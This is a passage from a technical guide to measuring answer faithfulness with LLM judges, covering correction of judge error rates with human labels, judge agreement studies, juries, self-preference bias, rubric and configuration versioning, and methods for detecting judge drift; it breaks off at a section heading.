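Here p is the observed rate over n judged claims, t is the corrected rate, m₀ is the number of bad claims that people labelled, and m₁ is the number of supported claims they labelled. With 10,000 judged claims and the 500 human labels in the example, the 95% interval is 86.2% ± 3.2 points. Judging a million claims would narrow it only to ± 3.1 points, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the human sample. If people had labelled 20 bad claims instead of 100, the interval would widen to ± 5.6 points.

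Lee, Zeng and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of human labels between good and bad claims. For this judge, roughly a third should go to bad claims, although only about one claim in seven is bad. The team can first label a small pilot of perhaps ten claims of each kind to get rough error rates before planning the rest.

These intervals treat claims as independent, but a judge that misreads a passage may get several claims in the same answer wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem when estimating how often reviewers of the same paper made similar comments. It resampled whole papers 10,000 times and recalculated the corrected rate each time, also randomly varying the judge's sensitivity (61/70) and specificity (91/94). A team can resample whole answers in the same way.

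Comparing two systems requires even more labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction separately to two test conditions. This reduced the difference between them from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, while the study's main rater put it at 7.0. The study concludes that 48 labelled rows per condition were too few for a precise figure.

If people are labelling claims anyway, the team may not need the judge to estimate the support rate. Labels for 500 random claims would give an interval of about ± 3.0 points, slightly narrower than the interval for the corrected estimate from 10,000 judgments. Under Lee, Zeng and colleagues' condition, if the true rate is 90%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 93% on both to give a better estimate than human labels alone. They tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers,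 and none was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of preferences.

The judge is more useful when the team can reuse the same 500 labels to correct next week's score or another answering model's score, which works as long as the judge's error rates don't change. The judge can also identify specific unsupported claims in answers that no person has labeled.

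A different method adjusts the human estimate instead of the judge's. It starts with the support rate people found in their sample, then adds some or all of the difference between the judge's rate on all the claims and its rate on that sample. For example, if people found 86.0% of the sampled claims supported, and the judge found 90.5% of the sample and 90.0% of all the claims supported, adding the full difference of −0.5 points gives 85.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that this adjustment has to use answers from the system the team is evaluating. The sample must also be random, so it can't include the extra bad claims.

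### How well judges agree with people

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval-based systems, built FaithJudge, a judge that uses human-labelled examples in its prompt. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Their main test used 75 articles, each summarized by ten language models, and people had marked the faults in every summary. To score one summary, FaithJudge was given the other nine for the same article, along with their human labels.

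The results are in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge scored 84.0%. It flagged 322 of 396 unfaithful summaries and passed 176 of 203 faithful ones. The best judge without examples, also o3-mini, scored 68.8%. The articles were unusually hard because the benchmark was built from those on which automatic checkers disagreed most.

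FaithJudge's 84.0% score excludes summaries with faults that annotators considered harmless or unclear. When Tamber and colleagues counted these as unfaithful, the score fell to 77.6%. They included 84 summaries with information that was missing from the article but supported by general knowledge, and FaithJudge passed 50 of them. Under a context-only rubric, all 50 passes would be errors.

The gain was smaller on answers to questions, which are closer to the output of a typical retrieval system. FaithJudge scored 85.4%, compared with 81.6% for the same model without examples. The method also needs labelled answers to the same question from the same passages, so it works for a fixed set of test questions that a team runs on every new version, but not for questions that users ask for the first time.

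*Judge's Verdict* has much broader coverage, but it measures correctness, so its results don't show how well a judge would check claims against retrieved passages. Han and colleagues had 54 models and three human annotators compare 1,994 answers with reference answers. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.80. Of the 54 models, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but only 27 also agreed with individual annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, or better. Newer models didn't always agree more closely with people. Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from 2024, had a kappa of 0.81, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.77.

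Goo and colleagues' study of citations, from July 2026, does test support. It compared five checkers with human labels on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages:

| Checker | Supported pairs accepted | Other pairs rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% | 0.46 |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 0.31 |
| Ragas | 30% | 96% | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa | 25% | 97% | 0.16 |

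AttrScore's figures make it look slightly better than it is, because the researchers used these same pairs to choose its prompt. When Goo and colleagues adjusted the thresholds of AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa so that each caught the same share of unsupported pairs, the three wrongly flagged similar numbers of supported pairs.

The study also shows why a team can't borrow error rates from someone else's data. GPT-4o accepted 93.3% of the 300 citations from real output. Correcting that rate with its error rates from the 208 pairs gives:

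> (0.933 + 0.916 − 1) ÷ (0.460 + 0.916 − 1) = 226%

A support rate can't exceed 100%, so GPT-4o must have made errors at different rates on the two sets. A smaller difference could have produced a figure that was also wrong but looked believable.

The prompt also affects how well a judge agrees with human labels. In Snowflake's test, MLflow's faithfulness prompt had a kappa of 0.42 and the TruLens prompt had 0.54, although both used GPT-4o. Most of the judges in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, so the studies are better evidence about methods than about what the newest models can do. A team that uses a late-2026 model should expect different error rates and measure them on its own claims.

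### Juries

Several judges can score the same answer, and the harness can then combine their scores. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, tried this with ten models. They compared the results with human scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. These are the results for faithfulness in retrieval-based answers:

| Method | Kendall's tau |
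|---|---|
| Plain average of all ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge (GPT-OSS-120B) | 0.63 |
| Average weighted to fit human scores | 0.65 |
| Jury chosen separately for each answer | 0.68 |

The plain average of the judges' scores did worse than the best single judge because weak judges counted as much as strong ones. The most successful method trained a small model for each judge to predict whether that judge would agree with people on a given answer. The models used features such as the answer's length, and the method then used the judges predicted most likely to agree. This requires many human labels, and the predictions only partly carried over to new subjects.

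All three judges that the researchers examined closely did worse on longer answers. Longer answers were more often partly faithful, and partly faithful answers are harder to recognise than fully faithful or mostly invented ones. A labelled set should therefore include long answers, and the team should check error rates for them separately.

A simple majority vote of several judges is not always more accurate than the best single judge. Tamber and colleagues combined three judges on four sets of answers. The vote's balanced accuracy was 0.7 to 3.1 points higher than the best single judge's on three of the sets, but 1.6 points lower on question answering. Because the combined verdict can also be wrong, the team needs to test it against human labels as it would a single judge's.

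### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may give higher scores to answers from the same model, or from related models by the same company. This is hard to measure, because those answers may really be better. *Play Favorites* separated the two explanations by using human scores as the measure of quality. It collected 5,364 answers from nine models, had people and the same nine models score them on six qualities including faithfulness, and fitted an equation that works roughly like this:

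> judge's score = judge's usual strictness + effect of the human score + bonus for its own answers + bonus for its family's answers

The bonus is above zero when a judge scores its own answers higher than the human scores would predict. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from their own model families, but Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference. Mistral Large's bonus for its own answers was larger on faithfulness than on most other qualities, while Llama 3 8B's bonus on faithfulness was negative.

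The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the difference in score between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so the effects could change which of the two ranked higher. The judges were models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

In a smaller check on faithfulness, Tamber and colleagues found little sign that the judges favoured their own answers. They had o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick each judge answers from all three models. Gemini ranked o3-mini first, with 29 unfaithful answers to Gemini's 31, while o3-mini and Llama both ranked Gemini first. The judges differed much more in strictness: Gemini marked 31 of its own answers as unfaithful, while o3-mini marked 52 of the same answers and Llama marked 71.

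Self-preference matters most when a team is choosing between answering models. The error correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for each model, which isn't true if it scores models from its own family more leniently. The team can use a judge from a company whose models aren't in the comparison, or label enough claims from each model to measure the judge's error rates for that model.

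## Versioning the rubric with the harness

The error rates a team measures on its human-labelled set apply to one judge configuration, meaning everything that determines the score for a fixed answer and context. They may stop applying if someone rewrites a sentence of the rubric, switches the judge model or changes how the code handles an unreadable reply. To compare scores over time, a team needs to know which configuration produced each one.

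### The parts of a judge configuration

| Part | Example of a change | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric text | Accept claims that are likely, not only those that must follow | More claims pass |
| Examples in the prompt | Add an example of an unsupported fee | The judge becomes stricter about fees |
| Claim extractor | Use a model that splits sentences more finely | Trivial claims raise the support rate |
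| Judge model and snapshot (a fixed, dated release) | Move to a newer snapshot | The judge makes different mistakes |
| Sampling settings | Lower the limit on reply length | Some replies end before the label |
| Passages | Change their order, or cut them at a length limit | The judge misses evidence |
| Reply parser (the code that reads the labels) | Accept only lower-case labels | The harness loses labels written in capitals |
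| Retries | Send failed calls to a backup model | The results mix two judges |
| Aggregation | Move a cut-off or remove the cap | Scores change while labels stay the same |

Less visible parts of the harness, such as how it handles replies it can't parse, can matter as much as the rubric. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 claims and the harness can't parse 40 of the replies. The judge labels 864 of the other 960 claims "supported". The support rate is 90.0% if the harness leaves out the 40 claims and 86.4% if it counts them as unsupported. If the harness asks the judge again and 30 of the 40 are labeled "supported", the rate is 89.4%.

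A length limit can cause a larger error. Suppose the harness cuts the library passage after its first sentence before sending it to the judge. The answering model received all three sentences, but the judge can now find support for only two of the six claims, so the support rate falls from 0.67 to 0.33. The final score stays at 2 because the cap had already lowered it to that level, so a team that stored only final scores would not notice the drop.

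### One repository, one release

The rubric and the code depend on each other, so they should change together. Suppose someone edits the rubric in a web tool and renames the label "contradicted" to "conflicting". The parser has no rule for the new label and treats it as "unsupported". An answer with nine supported claims and one contradicted claim on a minor point used to score 2 because the contradiction capped its score. It now scores 4, with no error message.

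If the rubric is in the same repository as the code, one commit records the version of both. Before each release, an automated test can then check that the parser recognises every label in the rubric. But subject experts such as doctors, lawyers or librarians may not use a code repository. They can still write the rubric in a separate tool, as long as each release includes a fixed copy and the harness never fetches the latest version.

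Microsoft keeps the rubric for its .NET evaluator in the library's source code, next to the sampling settings. Each release of the library therefore fixes both, but the caller chooses the judge model. Microsoft tuned the prompt for GPT-4o and warns that results can be especially poor with smaller or local models. The settings include a temperature of 0, which minimises randomness, and a limit of 800 tokens per reply. Since the prompt asks for the score last, a judge that writes longer explanations than GPT-4o could reach the limit before giving a score. The rubric has no version number of its own, so a team has to record the library release as well as the judge model.

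### Version numbers and defaults

MLflow versions the rubric in its older faithfulness metric. The caller can specify a version, which selects a code module containing the definition of faithfulness, the grading prompt, the default examples, and the default judge model and its settings.

If the caller doesn't name a metric version, MLflow uses the latest, so upgrading the package could change the rubric. Callers can also replace the examples, judge model and settings without changing the version label, so two teams could report the same version while using different judges.

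The version doesn't cover the summary statistics either, which the surrounding function sets to the mean, variance and 90th percentile. The 90th percentile is a poor warning sign when high scores are good, because it would be 5 even if 85% of answers scored 1 and the rest scored 5.

MLflow deprecated the metric in release 3.4.0, and users should move to its replacement. Teams with old scores from the metric should save a copy of the module, because the version number will be of little use if MLflow removes the code.

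Strands Agents' *Faithfulness Evaluator* describes a five-level judge for AI agents that uses a default Bedrock model and a built-in prompt unless the caller supplies others. A script that relies on both defaults doesn't show which model or rubric produced its scores.

### Bedrock's prompts for different judges

AWS publishes Bedrock's judge prompts in full so that people without a scientific background can see where the scores come from. Each judge model has its own page, so changing the judge model can also change the rubric.

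For jobs that evaluate retrieval-based systems, the faithfulness prompt in AWS's *Amazon Nova Micro* has the same wording as the one for Claude Opus 4.5. A team that switches between these judges keeps its faithfulness rubric, but not all the others. For example, the logical coherence rubric has three levels with Opus 4.5 but five with Nova Micro, plus a "not applicable" option.

Bedrock also has general model-evaluation jobs, in which the judge compares a response with the prompt that produced it. Their faithfulness prompts differ more:

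| Judge | Rule for evasive answers | Reply format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | Plain text |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Faithful by default | Plain text |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Faithful by default, stated twice | JSON |
| Nova Micro | Faithful by default, stated twice | JSON |

Three of these judges should give "I can't answer that" the top score. The prompt in AWS's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B Instruct* leaves the score to the judge. That wording dates from 2025 or earlier, so AWS may have changed it. AWS's *Anthropic Claude 3.5 Haiku* repeats the rule just before the reply format instructions.

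All four prompts also allow the answering model to use its own knowledge unless the task requires it to rely on the context. Bedrock therefore has two different rubrics called "faithfulness" for Opus 4.5. A true claim that is missing from the passages could pass under AWS's model-evaluation prompt and fail under its retrieval prompt. A record that reads "Bedrock faithfulness, Opus 4.5" doesn't show which rubric the team used.

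A team can avoid these differences by writing its own rubric. AWS's *Create a prompt for a custom metric* explains how to supply a prompt, a judge model and a scoring scale, which the team can keep in its repository.

### ROSE

*ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether a database query answers a user's question, and includes the judge's name in the name of the score. The tag "o3-2504" means the judge was OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. ROSE tests correctness, but the versioning policy would also work for faithfulness.

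A new judge replaces the current one only if it agrees better with experts on 585 labelled examples by all four of the study's measures: accuracy, kappa, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Earlier scores remain valid under their original tags.

The tag is useful because the choice of model affects kappa, which was 0.80 for o3, 0.70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 with the same method. But the tag leaves out the prompt, which mattered almost as much. ROSE normally judges in two stages, each with its own prompt. On 322 of the examples, merging the stages into a single prompt lowered o3's kappa from 0.81 to 0.66, though both designs would have the tag "o3-2504".

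Requiring an improvement on all four measures rejects any new judge that is worse on one of them, but it can also block a good change. On the same 322 examples, adding the second stage raised Gemini's kappa from 0.51 to 0.65 and lowered its F1 from 0.870 to 0.859. A new judge model with that pattern would fail the test. The policy also sets no minimum margin, so a candidate could pass by getting one or two more examples right by chance.

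### How open harnesses number their tasks

Inspect Evals is a collection of more than 200 tasks for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework. Its *Task Versioning* gives each task a number and a letter, such as 3-A. The number rises when a change could make results incomparable, such as a new prompt, different data, new scoring logic or a bug fix that affects results. The letter advances when a change could break someone's existing commands, such as a renamed setting. Neither goes back, so a task can move from 1-C to 2-C but not to 2-A.

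Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives an illustrative example in which GPT-4o scores 0.909 on version 3-A of a task and GPT-5 scores 0.955 on version 4-B. The newer version allows more time for each sample, which could explain some or all of the improvement. The suggested fix is to run GPT-4o on the new version or GPT-5 on the old one. A team that scores faithfulness can avoid the expense of generating new answers by judging its stored ones again.

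The Inspect Evals package has its own three-part version number. Under the project's *Versioning and Changelog Policy*, a fix to a scorer counts as a patch, the smallest kind of release. The same fix could raise a task's comparability number, so even a small package update may change a team's scores.

Two runs of the same task version can still use different judges, because Inspect allows tasks to take the judge model and its prompt as parameters. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* states that results with the same comparability number are comparable, but this holds only if those parameters also match.

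The LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source tool from the research group EleutherAI, uses a simpler rule. Its *Task Configuration Reference* tells developers to raise a task's version after any breaking change to its configuration and describe the change in the task's README. The configuration can include the prompt, sampling settings, the filters that process replies and the aggregation method. The harness is versioned separately from its tasks. Release 0.5 introduced a new scoring pipeline, according to the harness's *Migration Guide*, so a record should include both the task version and the harness version.

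### A numbering rule

A faithfulness team could use a three-part number, such as 3.1.0, in which each part has a fixed meaning for comparability:

| Part that rises | Kind of change | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| First | Breaks comparability | New label definitions, cut-offs, cap or list of critical topics; new extractor or judge model; a different limit on the context |
| Second | Needs a check | Clearer wording, new examples, passage order, sampling settings, claims per call, retries, parser fixes |
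| Third | Harmless | Comments, report layout, extra logging |

Changing the judge model always raises the first number of the version, even if the average score stays the same, because the new model may make mistakes on different answers. Raising that number after every edit would be simpler, but each increase either ends a trend line or requires the team to rescore old answers, which could discourage people from fixing a bad rubric.

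When a change needs a check, the team scores its anchor set twice with the old configuration and once with the new one. If the new labels differ from the old ones no more than the two old runs differ from each other, and the differences aren't mostly in one direction, the team raises the second number. Otherwise, it raises the first. Several small shifts can add up, so the team should compare the new configuration with the last one that got a new first number (3.0.0 in this example), not just the most recent one.

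A change is harmless only if the prompts and scores stay exactly the same. Code can test this without calling a model. It builds the prompts for some stored cases with both versions of the harness and compares them character by character, then runs the judge's stored replies through both versions and compares the scores.

### A sample record and change log

This made-up record describes one run of the library's evaluation:

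```json
{
  "run": "2026-12-01",
  "judge_config": "3.1.1",
  "commit": "8f3c2ad",
  "extractor": "extractor-2026-06-02",
  "judge": "judge-b-2026-09-14",
  "second_judge": "judge-c-2026-08-20",
  "settings": {"temperature": 0, "max_output_tokens": 4000},
  "claims_per_call": "all",
  "passages": {"order": "as retrieved", "length_limit": null},
  "retries": {"maximum": 2, "backup_model": null},
  "packages": "packages.lock",
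  "answering_system": "5.2",
  "document_index": "2026-11-30",
  "question_set": "library-400-v2",
  "answers": {"scored": 368, "no_claims": 30, "failed": 2},
  "levels": {"5": 214, "4": 71, "3": 38, "2": 34, "1": 11}
}
```

The commit identifies the rubric, examples, parser and aggregation rules. It can't identify a model on another company's servers, so the record names each model snapshot. The file "packages.lock" lists the exact release of every software package. The answering system, document index and question set also affect the results, but they have their own entries because they aren't part of the judge configuration. In this run, 45 of the 368 scored answers, or 12.2%, got a 1 or 2.

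The change log explains how the configuration reached version 3.1.1:

- **3.0.0, 6 October 2026.** Replaced judge A with judge B. Scored September's 368 answers again, and the number with a score of 1 or 2 rose from 36 to 46. Don't compare with 2.x scores.
- **3.1.0, 10 November 2026.** Added an example to show that "three weeks" matches "21 days". On the 200 anchor answers, three scores changed, two up and one down. Four had changed between two runs of 3.0.0. Comparable with 3.0.0.
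- **3.1.1, 24 November 2026.** The harness now saves each reply before parsing it. All prompts and scores matched in the replay test.

Without the second scoring of September's answers, recorded in the first entry, the team might have concluded from the rise from 9.8% to 12.5% that the answering system had got worse. The team would still need human labels to tell which judge was closer to the truth.

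### What to keep for scoring old answers again

The data a team needs depends on what it has changed:

| Change | Data needed from the old run | New model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs, cap or averaging | Labels and critical marks | None |
| Parser | The judge's complete replies | None |
| Rubric or judge | Question, retrieved context and claims | Judge |
| Extractor | Question, retrieved context and answer | Extractor and judge |

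The team should store the text of the retrieved passages in their original order, not just the document names, because someone may edit or delete the documents. The team should also keep the prompts exactly as the harness sent them, any human labels, and the code and package list for each version.

Users' questions may contain personal information, and the team may have to delete them after a certain time. The team can remove names and account details before storing a case, but it has to remove the same details from the question, context and answer. If a name remains in the answer but not in the context, a supported claim may look unsupported.

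The judge model may be the hardest part to keep available. Promptfoo, an open-source evaluation tool, lists models that AWS is withdrawing from Bedrock, including Claude Opus 4.1, which has an end date of January 8, 2027. After a model's end date, requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with AWS. Existing customers may also lose access after 15 days without using the model, so a team that runs its evaluation monthly could lose its judge between runs.

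A team that uses a hosted judge should therefore score its anchor set and a sample of recent answers with the replacement before the provider retires the old judge. A team using a model with downloadable weights avoids this deadline if it saves the weights and the software that runs them.

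## Detecting judge drift and deciding what to do

Judge drift is a change over time in how a judge's scores relate to the human standard they are meant to follow. It can happen when a hosted model changes but keeps the same name, so a run record of which judge the team requested may not reveal the change. It can also happen when the judge stays the same but becomes less accurate because people have started asking different questions.

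### Causes of drift

A provider may change a model's weights without changing its name, or change the software that runs it. *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in compressed language models, used Gemini and Claude as judges. A day after the first scoring, the researchers had both judges rescore 150 of the answers, having changed nothing themselves. Gemini gave a different label to 24 of the 75 answers it had first labelled "endorse", and it added none to that category. Claude moved no answers out of "endorse". The researchers then fixed the Gemini client software at one version, turned off its automatic updates and repeated the comparisons that the change had affected.

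Someone on the team may also edit the judge's prompt, perhaps telling it to be stricter, without raising the version number. This can change scores just as much.

The answers can change too. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with people because the cases it scores have changed. Suppose the library's judge did well on short questions about loans and fees, and the library then adds long tables of opening hours for its branches. If the judge often misreads tables, its error rate will rise although nobody has changed it.

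These causes leave different traces:

| Cause | Scores for old answers | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| New weights or serving software | Change | Score the anchor set again |
| Edited prompt or harness | Change | Score the anchor set again and check the change log |
| Different answers | Stay the same | Have people label new answers |

Some scores for old answers also change by chance. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning a judge that compares two models' answers, with nothing altered, changed 21.2% of the outcomes for individual prompts. The overall result moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points between reruns, but by up to four points with a different judge. A team therefore needs two runs from the same day as a baseline. Changing the judge can also alter a comparison between answering models. Mohammadi found that one model's lead of 0.10 disappeared under a second judge.

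### Drift in faithfulness scores

Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues (2026) measured drift in faithfulness scoring in *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability*. They were comparing ways to search aerospace requirements, and had judges give a yes or no on whether the retrieved context supported each answer. They saved 300 cases and had the judges score the identical inputs again eleven weeks later.

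| Judge | Time between runs | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Same day | 88% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | Eleven weeks | 56% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 | Eleven weeks | 48% and 51%, on two sets | About 0 |

GPT-5.4 passed 15 percentage points more answers in the later run, and GPT-4.1 passed 41 points more. The 15-point rise understates how much GPT-5.4 changed, because it reversed 44% of its verdicts. About 29.5% must have gone from unfaithful to faithful and 14.5% the other way, since these add up to 44 and differ by 15.

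The drift affected one of the study's conclusions. In the first round, GPT-4.1 judged answers less faithful when they depended on longer chains of linked requirements. Eleven weeks later, it passed 93% to 95% of a new sample, and the pattern had disappeared. GPT-5.4's verdicts originally showed the pattern with one of two search set-ups, but now showed it with both.

Both judges were dated snapshots, which are supposed to stay fixed. The study doesn't identify what changed, and a new default in the provider's interface or a change in the researchers' own code could look like a change in the model. It compares each judge only with its own earlier verdicts, so it can't show whether the earlier or later verdicts were more accurate. The answers came from one artificial collection of requirements. Still, the gap between 88% and 56% is far too large to be chance, and a team that relied on the snapshot's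 name would have missed it.

Other research on drift has mostly studied the scoring of research proposals, essays, general chatbot responses, summaries and shop conversations. Its methods apply better to faithfulness scoring than its numerical results do.

### What a new version can change

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that a newer judge will be stricter. They used three pairs of open-weight models, whose weights they could hold fixed. The old and new versions scored the same machine-learning research proposals, drawn from conference submissions whose weaknesses reviewers had already identified.

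| Update | Average shift, in standard deviations | Change in the top 30% | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly chance | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

These shifts were measured on a broad pool of proposals. On a smaller set chosen to include both clean and flawed ones, Qwen was 0.31 standard deviations more lenient and Gemma was 0.30 stricter.

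Zhang and Yang describe a judge with this equation:

> score = g(w · z + b)

Here z is the judge's assessment of each criterion, such as novelty or evidence, and w is the weight it gives each one. The offset b makes the judge generally lenient or strict, and g turns the result into a number on the scale. An update can change any of these, and each change needs a different remedy.

If b changes, all the scores shift by the same amount and keep their order, which is roughly what happened with Qwen. The team can calibrate by using a set of answers scored by both versions to convert old scores to the new scale.

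If w changes, the order of the items changes too. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. Two proposals that both scored 6 before might now score 5 and 7, and no conversion table can reproduce this because it gives each old score only one new score. The team has to rescore the old items with the new judge or keep the old judge.

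If g becomes flat, the judge's scores no longer distinguish better outputs from worse ones. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it separated clean proposals from flawed ones better than its predecessor. The failure was in turning its assessment into a number. The remedy is to withhold the judge, because calibration can't restore differences that the scores no longer contain.

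Mistral's problem also depended on the prompt and the task. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread, and the same model didn't collapse when it reviewed code.

Only part of the 59% turnover in Mistral's top 30% is due to the update. When version 3.1 scored the proposals twice, 38% of its selection changed. Allowing for this kind of noise, Zhang and Yang attribute about 14 percentage points of turnover to the new version, compared with 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma.

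They also tested whether greater knowledge explained the new versions' different scores. Giving both versions the same facts about each proposal barely narrowed the gap between their scores, and they ruled out an effect of 0.143 standard deviations or more. Calibration had limits even where the ranking of proposals was fairly stable. For Qwen and Gemma, a linear conversion of the scores accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed, so it can correct the average but leave most of the individual differences in place.

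A judge model's size and release date are also weak guides to its quality. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax. According to Zhang and Yang's summary, only the step from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size clearly improved accuracy.

### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on anchors before it scores anything important. They used 48 proposals, of which 12 were clean, 12 were flawed and 24 were ordinary. Scoring each one twice with both versions takes 192 calls. The team then asks three questions in order:

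| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | More than half the scores are identical, or clean and flawed items differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold it |
| Has the order changed? | The versions' rankings agree less with each other than either version's do with its own rerun | Rescore, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | The versions disagree on whether to accept more than 10% of items | Calibrate |

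The order matters because a judge that gives everything the same score could otherwise be mistaken for a lenient one. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing most of their data, then tried them on two new pairs. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and DeepSeek's larger V4 model was 0.42 more lenient than its smaller one. The audit recommended calibration for both pairs.

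The two GPT versions made different accept decisions on 12.5% of the anchors but on 33% of a larger pool of 220 proposals, so the anchor results understated the shift. Calibration reduced the disagreement on the larger pool to 19%. A small audit can catch a broken judge, but a team should measure the size of a shift on its ordinary answers.

The first warning sign needs adjusting for faithfulness labels. If the context supports 80% of the anchor claims, a perfect judge will label 80% of them "supported" and fail the test. A better test is how many known bad claims the judge still rejects, which requires enough bad claims in the set. Small random samples are risky. When Zhang and Yang drew eight anchors at random, 62% of the draws couldn't be used to compare clean and flawed items. About 24 anchors, chosen to include both kinds, were enough for judges that hadn't collapsed.

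### Essay scores moved in both directions

*LLM Judges as Raters* compared scores from older and newer judges on 977 Brazilian exam essays, marked from 0 to 1,000. The updates moved the average in both directions, even within one model family:

| Update | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
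| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its students' average score fall by 133 points with no change in their writing. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline on average, with a typical error of about 7 points for a single calibration. Calibration helped less with individual essays. Across the judges, it reduced the typical distance from the human score from 191 points to between 154 and 178, depending on the method.

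A small anchor set can detect shifts of this size because it compares scores for the same essays. The test statistic is:

> t = average change ÷ (standard deviation of the changes ÷ √number of anchors)

With 20 essays, this test would catch four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The 19-point Opus shift needed about 100 essays. If the changes had a standard deviation of 50 points, a 19-point shift across 20 essays would give t = 19 ÷ 11.2 = 1.7, which is too small to be convincing. With 100 essays, t would be 3.8.

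Tracking agreement with people is a less efficient way to detect drift. Weighted kappa on 20 essays would have detected the 133-point shift 77% of the time, and it wouldn't have shown whether the new judge was stricter or more lenient. Correlation is even worse, because all twelve judges in the study had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, although their average scores differed by up to 219 points.

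The study also had each judge score 12 fixed essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. In one check, all 12 requests to Sonnet 4 failed, which revealed that the provider had withdrawn the model from accounts like the researcher's partway through data collection.

### Was it the system or the judge?

When a live score falls, either the system or the judge may have changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two with a second set of scores. The method works like this:

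1. Before monitoring begins, people score a fixed set of anchors. The judge scores them too, and the team records the average gap between the judge and the people.
2. While the judge scores live answers, the harness regularly gives it a randomly chosen anchor, for example after every fifth answer.
3. The harness calculates the gap between the judge's new score and the human score. With scores from 0 to 1, it uses (judge's score − human score + 1) ÷ 2, which also runs from 0 to 1.
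4. It adds each gap to a running total of evidence that the judge has changed, and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold.
5. A separate monitor raises an alarm if live scores fall.
6. A rule compares the two alarms and blames the judge, the system or neither.

The anchors and their human scores never change, so a worse answering system can't affect them. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes by more than chance would explain, the judge must have changed.

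The fourth step works like a series of bets. The harness starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that each gap will be below the original average, as it would be if the judge had become stricter:

> new total = old total × [1 + stake × (original average gap − new gap)]

The harness sets the stake using only earlier gaps. A second series of bets uses the opposite sign to detect a more lenient judge. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that a given total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often someone checks. Across both series, the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

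For example, faithfulness scores from 1 to 5 convert to a 0 to 1 scale as (score − 1) ÷ 4, so a drop of 0.3 levels becomes 0.075, and the gap falls by half of that, 0.0375. If the original average gap was 0.5, the largest allowed stake is 2, and each anchor multiplies the total by 1 + 2 × 0.0375 = 1.075. The total passes 20 after 42 anchors, or 210 live answers if there is one anchor for every five. Real scores vary from anchor to anchor, so passing 20 would usually take more anchors.

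Checking an ordinary test repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run 20 times on independent data, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Li tried a common version, a rolling z-test that compares recent gaps with the original average after every new anchor. It raised false alarms on 75% of streams where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting method.

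Because a stricter judge also lowers the live scores, the rule in the last step considers both alarms. The team attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of answers after the live alarm. If there is a live alarm but no anchor alarm within that window, the team attributes the change to the system. If both have changed, the team still attributes the change to the judge, because it can't trust the live scores until it has dealt with the judge.

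### How well the method worked

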